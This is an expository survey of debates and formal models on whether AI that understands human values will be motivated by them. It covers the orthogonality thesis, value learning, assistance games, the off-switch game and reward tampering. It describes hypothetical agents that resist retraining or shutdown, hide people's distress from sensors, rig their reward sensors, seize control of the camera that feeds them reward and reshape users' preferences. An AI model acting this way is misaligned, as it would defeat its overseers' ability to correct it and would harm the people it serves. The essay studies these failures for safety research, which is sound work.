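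Suppose a machine that runs a titanium factory has two plans. It predicts that the first will yield 1,000 titanium cubes a day and poison the town's water, and that the second will yield 600 and leave the water clean. With the same predictions, it chooses the first plan if its objective is to maximize cubes and the second if its objective is to maximize the number of healthy townspeople. Better information about the illness the water would cause, including how the townspeople would feel about it, improves the machine's prediction of the first plan's effects but does not change how many cubes that plan yields.

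Yudkowsky and Soares write that such a machine could "ace a written exam on ethics" while still choosing whichever option makes the most cubes. They accept that moral argument can change a person's mind, sometimes in ways the person never expected. They attribute this to people's preferences about what to prefer, which the argument can appeal to.

The cube example is convincing for a system whose predictions and objective are separate parts, because an engineer could replace one and keep the other. Its implications are less clear for a neural network in which knowledge and motives share the same parameters and nobody can locate the objective. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the thesis does not cover how hard it is to create an AI with a given goal, since any training method makes some preferences easier to instil than others. Most of the later argument is about that difficulty.

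### A genie that knows what its makers meant

People often respond to stories about runaway machines by saying that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what its makers wanted. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied to this in the 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He accepts that a superintelligence would understand us, perhaps better than we understand ourselves. But he argues that programmers would first build a modest system, which he calls a seed, and write its objective while they still understood human values imperfectly. The seed would then improve itself until it became a superintelligence. By then it could work out what objective the programmers should have written, but it would still choose its actions, including any changes to itself, according to the one they gave it.

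Programmers who want a seed AI to adopt human values once it is clever enough to understand them must still write that instruction in terms that pick out the right values, before there is a superintelligence to help. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Magical Categories*, Bensinger wrote that it may make no sense to imagine a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values, but an AI could well be too dumb to understand them and still be able to program an AI smarter than itself.

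The AI researcher Matthew Barnett points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that Bensinger's genie faithfully pursues the objective in its code but does not care what the programmers meant by it. The essay's title has misled some readers into picturing a disobedient machine. Barnett also quotes a comparison from MIRI's 2017 research agenda. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction do not come to find contraceptives abhorrent, so they can understand the process that made them without changing their preferences.

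Bensinger's conclusion depends on two premises besides the machine's intelligence. The first is that knowing the designers' intentions affects what a machine does only if its motives already give those intentions some weight. The second is that the designers must settle the machine's motives before it knows what they intend. Critics differ on which premise they reject.

### Why good parenting might not work on a machine

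Hibbard compared his machine to a baby whose liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Yudkowsky attacks this kind of comparison in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, an essay in his collection the Sequences. The name comes from a story about a science fiction programme in which a spaceship captain boards an alien ship and finds the lever that makes it dematerialise. He carries the lever back to his own ship, expecting it to work there without the less visible machinery it controls.

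Yudkowsky argues that kind and occasionally strict parents help to make a child kind because the child has inherited machinery that responds to kindness. He compares this to an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The animal needs genes for the coat, for detecting cold and for connecting the two, so the conditional response takes more machinery than growing a thick coat regardless of the weather. A paperclip maximiser raised by loving parents would presumably learn a good deal about them, but it would still grow up to be a paperclip maximiser.

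This is a strong objection to the hope that a machine will absorb kindness from kind people. It applies directly to reaction signals, because a smile's effect on a machine depends on how the designers or the training have made the machine respond to it. Yudkowsky also says that programmers would have to craft each humanlike response line by line. That claim has not held up, since modern training produces complicated responses to tone and context that no programmer wrote. But somebody still has to find out which responses the training has produced, and a polite answer to a polite user could come from several different underlying responses.

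### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, rejects the premise about motives. He does not think a machine could know its goal contradicts its designers' intentions, act on the goal anyway, and still count as intelligent. His title refers to a scenario the psychologist Gary Marcus described in the *New Yorker*, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. In a variant from MIRI, a superintelligence rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested that.

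Loosemore starts from what an intelligent machine would know about itself. It would know that many of its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that its probabilities may be wrong. It would also know that it often has to cut a search short, and that where it stops can affect the answer. So it would know that it sometimes reaches conclusions that make no sense. If its programmers then say that a design error has led it to a plan that violently conflicts with what they intended, it ought to take this as a sign that it has erred. The nanny story works only if the machine replies "I don't care", and Loosemore calls the assumption behind that reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He expects any intelligent machine built on the doctrine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.

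A machine that ignored evidence of its mistakes about happiness would presumably also ignore evidence of its mistakes about locks and power supplies, so people would have little trouble stopping it.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on the machine's objective. If the objective is to give people what they themselves mean by happiness, their screams are excellent evidence that the drip is wrong, and a machine that ignored them would be reasoning badly, as Loosemore says. Suppose instead that the code counts dopamine molecules in human brains. The machine can believe the programmers when they say they wrote the wrong code, but their protest is no evidence that the drip will deliver less dopamine. The machine has made no mistake by the standard that selects its actions, so knowing that it is fallible gives it nothing to correct. If it considers redesigning itself, it will compare designs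 by how much dopamine each would deliver. It can also accept all the evidence about locks. Loosemore treats a conflict with the designers' intentions as an error in the machine's reasoning, but in this second case the error is in what the designers built.

He does better on the practical question of how to build a machine that would listen. One of his suggestions is a checking program that compares the machine's motives with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check a very good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before it acts would rewire them first. A rule against unapproved actions, unlike a goal of obtaining approval, would forbid the rewiring too. The designers would still have to build the rule in and make it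 cover such cases.

Loosemore also suggests dropping the single written goal. In what he calls a swarm relaxation system, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and motives work the same way as thoughts. The drip would satisfy a constraint about pleasure but violate others about consent and about what people ordinarily call a good life, so the system would settle on a different plan. Loosemore observes that the world's roughly seven billion humans are intelligences of approximately this type, whereas nobody has built a logical machine with general human abilities. Today's language models, which spread what they learn over billions of parameters, are closer to his swarm than to the logical machine he criticized. But the poker player is a swarm system too, so the design alone does not determine whose interests get weight.

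### Deep abstractions and goals that keep learning

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented under *Magical Categories* that the ability to form reliable deep abstractions is a key to intelligence, perhaps the key. He concluded that a superintelligence would understand the difference between smiling faces and happy people, and would not fill the world with smiley-faces out of confusion, writing, "It's not that stupid." He added in the same comment that such a machine could still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, although people sometimes cite his comment as an argument against it.

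Yudkowsky replied that an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, so no single deep abstraction determines how a machine should classify it. Legg's comment is most useful as an objection to the idea that disaster would come from a failure to understand. If a superintelligence produced smiley faces, the explanation would have to be its goal or how it came to have that goal.

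TheAncientGeek, a commenter on the same post, rejected the premise about timing. He said Bensinger was assuming that programmers would keep the objective separate from everything the machine learned. He argued that if they let the machine's moral sense develop along with the rest of its knowledge, each generation of machines should get better at ethics, as it would at mathematics.

Bensinger answered that we know how to reward progress in arithmetic because we can check the sums. We have no agreed test of moral progress, so a machine could steadily approach something other than what we wanted, and nobody would know in advance. He added that a changing objective is harder to predict than a fixed one. Another commenter asked what would stop a machine from working out the best morality for a society and then ignoring it in favour of paperclips. TheAncientGeek replied that its motivational system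 would. He accepted that the machine would need suitable goals, and wanted only to avoid having to program a detailed account of human ethics beforehand.

With that concession, the two sides are closer than they sounded. A value learner works this way, since the machine learns the content of human values but its designers supply the aim of following them. Bensinger himself wrote that code which made an AI care about its programmers' true intentions would be a solution. The two sides still disagreed about how hard that code would be to write.

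### What language models changed

For years there were no examples to inform the argument, because no machine could discuss human values sensibly. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Barnett argued that MIRI should consider the problem easier than it had previously thought.

Barnett's argument is narrower than its critics sometimes suppose, and he says explicitly that he is not claiming GPT-4 cares about maximising human value. He separates the task of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the task of making an AI maximise that function. He claims that MIRI used to consider both tasks hard, and that GPT-4 has made the first much easier. GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and does what users intend, even when their instructions are imprecise. Barnett stresses that anybody can ask it a question and read the answer.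 A machine that merely understood human values might lie about them or not reveal them, whereas a successor to GPT-4 could serve as a "human value function" that other software consults.

Part of Barnett's evidence comes from older MIRI writing. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a wish-granting device called the Outcome Pump, whose user wants to save his mother from a burning building. He wishes for her to be far from the building's centre but doesn't specify, among other things, that she be alive and unburned. The device avoids any future in which he presses its Regret Button, but a future in which a burning beam crushes him before he reaches the button would still count as a success. Soares likewise wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human being "would be no easy task". Barnett reads these passages as saying that it would be hard to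 convey what people want, and GPT-4 plainly knows that someone in the user's position wants his mother out alive.

MIRI's researchers answered that he had misunderstood their point. Yudkowsky said he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to have trouble modelling reality accurately. Soares recalled that people had always assumed an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they valued, "but the hard bit is in making it care". One of the researchers conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to develop such good language skills so early, before it could match people in general science.

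Barnett has the stronger historical argument. In a 2017 talk, Soares said that the critical work lay mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the optimiser to the result, which names both tasks. But MIRI is right about motivation, because a model that judges outcomes accurately gives a machine no motive until someone connects the two. Connecting them also makes the model's mistakes matter more. Suppose the model wrongly approves one in every 1,000 bad plans. A person who asks it about ten plans will probably never meet a mistake, but an optimiser that searches a million bad plans for ones the model approves will find about 1,000. Barnett replies that the old essays asked only for the judgements an ordinary person would make. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary judgement is good enough to withstand such a search.

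He has since gone further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He grants that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises as a person's would. He adds that this does not immediately imply that smarter-than-human AIs will be easy to align. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The three have a stake in this debate because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

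In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether a machine might acquire some concern for people from its reading. The text that language models train on does include the idea of free people getting what they want. But they guess that AIs won't acquire preferences just by coming across concepts. They suspect that acquiring preferences this way is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past. Even if a machine did come to prefer that free people get what they want, they argue, that preference could take many forms, most of them bad for us. The machine might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

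The examples show that an AI could "care about people" in many different ways. They are weaker evidence of what training will produce, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not intend the examples as predictions. The two also accept that humanity could one day point an AI at human preferences indirectly, without listing them all, but they consider this a pipe dream with present methods, in which developers train huge networks that nobody understands.

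### Concepts that arrive early

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the same possibility in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* and gives it more weight. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have to understand words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" before developers train them to act as assistants. Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what these words mean without being motivated by them, and cites Bensinger's phrase. But he thinks that if a system already has these concepts when later training shapes its motives, the motives are more likely to form around them.

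Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have given our ancestors a direct desire for genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. People discovered it long after their desires had taken shape, which is one reason they remain content to use contraceptives. A language model learns about honesty much sooner, so the understanding no longer has to come after the motives, as it does in Bensinger's argument. Carlsmith concludes only that this makes it more likely that training will produce the intended motive. That seems right, because having a concept early makes it available to training without determining what training does with it. The model also learns about flattery and revenge early, so those concepts are available to training too.

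Carlsmith finds some support in how current systems behave. Fairly basic training on human feedback has produced behaviour that holds up reasonably well in situations somewhat unlike those in training. Most of the misbehaviour known when he wrote, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, involved aims that a person can recognise, like finishing a task. He complains that people who worry about AI often count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence and ignore the good behaviour. Researchers who look inside the networks often find concepts that humans can recognise, though he warns of serious selection effects, since these concepts are the easiest for people to find.

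Carlsmith still expects AIs built with present techniques to have motives that are strange in important ways, and he found some published transcripts of a model's reasoning creepy. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how much this matters. He agrees that an AI that optimised the whole future would need almost exactly the right values, but he would rather build one that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can sort cat pictures well enough without seeing cats as we do. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to aim for an AI that accepts correction, but they expect the attempt to fail. Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he too is alarmed at having to try. He was about to start work at Anthropic, an AI developer, when he wrote that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to turn down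 power "seems extremely dangerous".

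## Formal models of when evidence about people changes what an agent pursues

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree largely about which motives training will give a neural network. A theorist building a formal model sets that question aside, writes down an objective, assumes that the agent pursues it perfectly, and works out what the agent will do. Such a model cannot predict the result of a training run, but it can show whether information about people would change an agent's aims if the agent had exactly the objective its designers wrote.

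### Three machines that notice distress

Suppose a paperclip machine has three plans. Plan A makes 100 paperclips and distresses the neighbours. Plan B makes 60 and distresses nobody. Plan C makes 90 and distresses the neighbours as much as plan A does, but hides their distress by cutting off their telephones and keeping them away from the cameras.

A clip counter is a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips. It assigns a 50% chance that visible distress will lead somebody to close the factory before any paperclips come out, so it scores plan A, which would otherwise make 100, at 0.5 × 100 = 50. A penalised counter loses 200 points whenever its sensors detect a distress signal.

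The third machine is a value learner that aims to satisfy the neighbours' preferences. It knows that they value each paperclip at one point. It assigns a probability of only 10 per cent to the distress itself mattering to them, but if it does matter, the loss is 200 points. The expected loss is therefore 20 points, and the machine initially ranks plan A first. Then a short trial of plan A brings bitter complaints. The machine assigns such complaints a probability of 0.9 if the distress matters to people and 0.05 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it matters rises to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), or two-thirds, and the expected loss rises to 133 points.

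| Machine | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip counter | 50 | 60 | 90 | C |
| Penalised counter | −100 | 60 | 90 | C |
| Value learner before the complaints | 80 | 60 | 70 | A |
| Value learner after the complaints | −33 | 60 | −43 | B |

Without plan C, all three machines would choose plan B after the complaints, and an observer could not tell them apart. Only the value learner would choose it because people mind. Hiding the distress doesn't help the value learner, because its score depends on what happens to the neighbours, not on what its sensors detect.

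The complaints have changed how the value learner ranks outcomes, including outcomes that nobody would ever discover, but its underlying aim is still to satisfy the neighbours. Its choice of plan also depends on the initial probabilities its designers gave it. If it had started with a 0.1 per cent probability that distress matters, the same complaints would have raised it to less than 2 per cent, and the learner would have gone ahead with plan A.

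### Why a utility maximiser keeps its utility function

Engineers might offer to rewrite the clip counter so that it loses 200 points for any distress, detected or not. The clip counter evaluates this offer by its current objective. If it accepts, it will then choose plan B and make 60 paperclips instead of the 90 it would make by refusing, so it has a reason to refuse.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals for this reason. Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about his Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility. The proof uses the machine's current utility function, so the machine can adopt a new one only if it proves that doing so increases expected utility under the current one.

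Hibbard (2011) proved a version of this claim in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent chooses both its next action and the policy it will follow afterwards, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. The proof is by contradiction. If a different policy were strictly better after some sequence of events, it would still be strictly better after at least one observation the agent could make next. But the agent's own policy, by definition, takes the best available continuation after every sequence of events, so no other policy can be strictly better. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that nothing in its environment can read or alter its program, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement.

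*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent's behavior depends heavily on how it evaluates its future. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score of 1.

They consider three designs for this program:

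- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it types the command.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as though its way of choosing could never change. It is indifferent to typing the command and might ruin itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and predicts correctly that its altered self would play bad chess, so it leaves the command alone.

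For the realistic design, Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard had proved this only for an agent with a suitable rule for breaking ties. The stronger theorem still assumes that the agent knows which of its actions are self-modifications. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the program that displays the chessboard.

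A realistic agent protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one, which makes these proofs less reassuring. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that such an agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake. But the theorems concern changes that the agent itself chooses, so they don't rule out retraining by engineers, which doesn't need the agent's consent. They show only that an agent of this kind would have a reason to prevent the retraining if it could.

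### Value learners and the urge to stop learning

A value learner escapes this trap if its designers define its objective in the right way. Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should have a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each one, which depends on everything the agent has seen and done. In simplified notation, it gives an action a the score

Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

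where h is a complete history that might follow the action and U is one of the utility functions in the pool. The important term is P(U | h). The agent judges each possible future by the utility functions that the evidence in that future would support, not by its present best guess.

The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose the paperclip machine has not yet run its trial and could start plan A with its learning switched off, which scores 80. If it runs the trial, there is a 13.5 per cent chance of complaints, after which it will choose plan B, worth 60. If there are no complaints, the probability that distress matters will fall to about 1.2 per cent, and it will choose plan A, now worth 97.7. The average is 92.6, so a machine that uses Dewey's formula will run the trial, provided that doing so does not itself lower the score.

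A machine that scores every future by its present estimate reaches the opposite conclusion. It gives plan A a score of 80 whatever it may learn later, and it counts a switch to plan B as a loss of 20. It therefore scores the trial at 0.135 × 60 + 0.865 × 80 = 77.3, which is less than 80, so it prefers to switch its learning off. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn about this case, as does Soares. Both machines start with the same beliefs about people and update them in the same way, and differ only in which estimate they use to judge the future.

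### Hibbard asks modelled people to judge the future

Hibbard replaced his 2001 proposal, which relied on people's smiles, with a design in which people's judgements determine the machine's utility. His *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) divides the work between two agents because he thought only a powerful AI could learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI would not be safe until it had learned them.

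The first agent only learns. It watches people for a fixed period while many safe AI systems of roughly human ability talk with them, then reports a model of the world that includes a model of every person. Hibbard proved that this agent has no reason to manipulate anyone, because it selects the model that best explains past events and makes no predictions about the effects of its report. The proof assumes that the human-level systems are safe.

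The second agent acts, and it uses the model to compute its utility function. To score a possible future, it lets the model of each person explore a simulation of that future and then asks for a number between 0 and 1. The formula for a person d is

u_d(z′) = Σ P(z″ | z₀) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z₀).

Here z₀ is the modelled person's present state, z′ is the future they are judging, z″ is one way the interview could go, and w is the number they give at the end. Only interviews that produce an answer within a reasonable time count. If the modelled person has a 30 per cent chance of answering 0.2, a 50 per cent chance of answering 0.4 and a 20 per cent chance of never answering, their score for that future is (0.06 + 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.325.

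The agent then passes each person's score through a curve that is steeper at low scores, and averages the results over everyone alive when the agent starts. With the curve x(3 − x)/2, for instance, raising a miserable person's score from 0.2 to 0.3 adds nearly twice as much to the average as raising a contented person's from 0.8 to 0.9. Hibbard had described this priority in 2001 as a mother's attention to her worst-off child, but had not given a formula for it.

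Hibbard has people today judge each possible future. Asking the people in that future would be easier, but the machine could then raise its score by changing them. Suppose that people today would give an ordinary future 0.7 and a future of permanent sedation 0.1, but that sedated people would give their own condition 1.0. The machine would sedate everyone if it used the future values, but not if it used the present ones. Hibbard also fixed the list of people whose values count, since a machine could otherwise create new people who are easy to please. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) kept the idea of judging outcomes at one time from the standpoint of people at another.

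Fixed values raise another problem, because people change their minds and new people are born. Hibbard thought the agent should periodically redefine its utility function. He noted that the proofs that agents preserve their goals would not rule this out if the redefinition were part of the agent's design instead of an action it chooses. He also admitted that letting the utility function change could be risky.

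Hibbard offered no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argued that it would never cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest score. This is a good argument if the modelled people understand what they are shown, but, as he acknowledged, they see a short visualisation of the world and don't experience living in it. An agent that searches through enough futures may therefore find some that look excellent in a short visualisation but would be terrible to live in.

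### Assistance games and Russell's three principles

Hibbard's second agent acts on a model that another agent has learned. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combines learning and acting in one process, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world, both their actions, and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value and learns from what the person does.

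A robot that watches someone in the morning will infer that she strongly wants coffee. In an assistance game, the robot then wants her to have coffee, whereas a robot that copied her reward function would mistakenly want coffee for itself.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the same paper, she first makes two items from any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she chooses the most valuable items for herself at the time, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gets 1.00, but a robot that understands what she is signaling makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second.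 A robot that assumes people always act for immediate benefit would misread such lessons.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later summarised the approach as three principles in *Human Compatible* (2019): the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The value learner in the paperclip example follows all three, while the penalised counter breaks the first because its objective refers to signals rather than preferences.

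The theory of assistance games describes the best that a person and a robot could do if they had agreed on their strategies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors call such agreement clearly infeasible in reality. The amount of computation required also grows very quickly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In the paper's larger problems, the simulated person still taught and the robot still learned from it.

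*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft and tested it with real people. The assistant had to work out which of more than 10^400 possible structures its user wanted. Participants needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant on a large problem, but weaker evidence about safety, because an assistant that places blocks has little to gain from deceiving or overruling anyone.

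### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses safety by modeling a robot that can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her.

If an action is worth +40 with probability p and −60 otherwise, a robot that acts immediately has an expected value of 40p − 60(1 − p). If it waits for a person who never makes mistakes, she permits the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 40p. Waiting is better whenever p is less than 1. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that a robot that thinks an action might be good or bad always gains by deferring to a rational person.

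The proof depends on the robot treating a press of the switch as evidence that its proposed action is bad. If it treats a press as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting never beats the better of acting immediately and switching itself off.

Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 40p(1 − e) − 60(1 − p)e. The table shows how high e can be before the robot prefers to act without asking.

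| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 32 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 36 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 39.9 | 39.96 | 0.15% |

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors derived a similar trade-off for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

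Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person permits an action worth U, and its slope π′ shows how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot is more willing to wait for her decision when it is more uncertain about the action's value, and less willing when her decision depends less on that value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumption of a normal distribution, which it called typically unrealistic, and used five statistics to characterise the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

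Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. An extremely uncertain robot can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Whether deference fades with confidence

The table shows why critics doubt that uncertainty will keep a machine obedient. As the machine learns more about people, p approaches 1, and even a careful supervisor will eventually make too many mistakes to be worth consulting. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned everything it expects to learn from people has no further reason to let them correct it, even if what it has learned is wrong.

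Russell and his co-authors addressed part of this in the 2016 paper. They don't regard all loss of deference as a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also point out that a machine could know a person's preferences exactly and still gain by listening to her, because she may know a fact that it doesn't. A medical robot might know how a patient weighs pain against drowsiness but not know about her allergy. They also say designers must represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine will be hard to correct.

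How well this answers the critics depends on whether the machine's confidence is justified. Suppose the supervisor makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time and the machine estimates p at 0.99. If that estimate is correct, acting immediately is worth 39 and waiting is worth 37.6, so the supervisor is better off on average when the machine ignores her. If p is really 0.8, acting immediately is worth 20 and waiting is worth 29.8, but the machine will still ignore her because it bases its choice on its estimate of 0.99.

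The critics' case is therefore strongest when the machine starts with a mistaken assumption that no amount of evidence will correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases where a programmer's mistake in specifying the range of possible reward functions removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Russell's reply works for a machine with a sound model of people, but the theorems give no protection when the model is unsound, which is when an off switch is most valuable.

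People may also give a bad instruction without making any error of reasoning. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the machine see different things, and even a machine that assists a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, a supervisor who can't see that a cooling system is about to fail may sensibly refuse the only action that would save it.

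Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors mention another weakness in their model. The off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If it had others, the robot might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Tampering with the evidence

A machine that learns about people from signals may be able to change those signals. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied an extreme case, an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They argued that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would use the box to show itself maximum reward and ignore the outside world.

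Hibbard answered in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the utility function should refer to the agent's model of the world rather than its observations. In one of his examples, an agent scores a point when it correctly predicts the next value of a variable it can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the variable can predict three values in four correctly and guess the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. If it used the delusion box, it could no longer see the variable and its average would fall to 0.5, so it does not use the box.

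The example works because this world is partly random. Hibbard acknowledged that in a completely predictable world, an agent with a perfect model would lose nothing if it stopped looking. His approach also requires the designers' description of what they value to match something in the model the agent eventually learns. Soares illustrates how this can fail with a machine whose programmers define diamond in terms of carbon atoms. If the machine later adopts a theory of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find anything in its model that counts as diamond. A term like "distress" could also stop matching anything in an agent's model.

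Value learners can also have a subtler incentive to influence what they will learn. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when this problem arises for some types of agent and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. He also suggested a principle called conservation of expected ethics, under which an agent may expect to learn but should not expect its choice of action to move its beliefs about right and wrong in a particular direction. The paperclip machine's trial satisfies this principle because it has a 13.5 per cent chance of raising the machine's belief that distress matters to two-thirds and an 86.5 per cent chance of lowering it to 1.2 per cent, which average out at the original 10 per cent. A plan to interview only neighbours who own shares in the factory would violate the principle, because the machine could predict that its belief would fall.

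*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) turns a version of this principle into a constraint on action. Its agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. In one example, the agent assigns a probability of two-thirds to losing at chess being worth −1 and one-third to it being worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to +1, because it counts that reading as proof that losing is good and so gives the plan the maximum score.

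The constraint permits an action only if the agent's prediction of its reward afterward matches what its beliefs about utility imply. With a rigged sensor, the agent would predict a reward of +1 with certainty, but its beliefs imply only a one-third chance that a loss deserves +1, so the constraint forbids rigging the sensor. Losing without rigging the sensor has an expected value of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Applied to smiles, the constraint would rule out a drug that guarantees a smile if the machine is still unsure whether the drugged person is better off.

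Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent under this constraint has no incentive to tamper. They assumed that the agent takes one action and receives one reward, that at least one permitted action exists, and that its predictions agree with its beliefs about utility whenever its sensors are accurate. They also assumed that sensors fail only if the agent deliberately interferes with them. They tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, where an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a rigged sensor. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only from states with accurate sensors. They left open how to make the agent's predictions and beliefs agree in a realistic system, and how to extend the proof to a long series of actions.

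Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne were more pessimistic in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is, and a camera that reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent's history fits equally well with its reward being the number on the box or the number the camera reads. It can test which is correct by putting a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward is the number the camera reads, the agent will have an incentive to control the camera permanently and keep people from interfering. They argue that approximate solutions to assistance games can fail in a similar way, because the machine may learn to value the physical record of what people do.

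The conclusion depends on several assumptions and has not been proved for every design. The agent must be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses, must plan rationally under uncertainty, and must have no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended. It must also expect to lose little by running the experiment and have some feasible way to take control. The assumption about built-in preference is the easiest to challenge, since a training method might favour the intended hypothesis. Alex Turner also argued in 2022 that agents trained by reinforcement need not pursue reward. Both objections give reason to hope that a particular system will not behave this way, but neither explains how to guarantee it.

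### Preferences that the machine can change

Most of these models assume that the person wants the same things throughout. But in Carroll and colleagues' *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the person's reward function can change over time, and the machine's actions can affect how it changes.

Suppose a news app's reader gets 6 points a month from calm reporting and 2 from outrage. A month of outrage would change her tastes, and she would then get 9 points a month from outrage and 3 from calm reporting. If the app scores each month by her tastes that month, a year of outrage scores 2 + 11 × 9 = 101 and a year of calm reporting scores 72. If it scores the whole year by her original tastes, outrage scores 24 and calm reporting still scores 72. An app that maximizes the first score would therefore choose to change her tastes, even if it knew her feelings perfectly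 at every moment.

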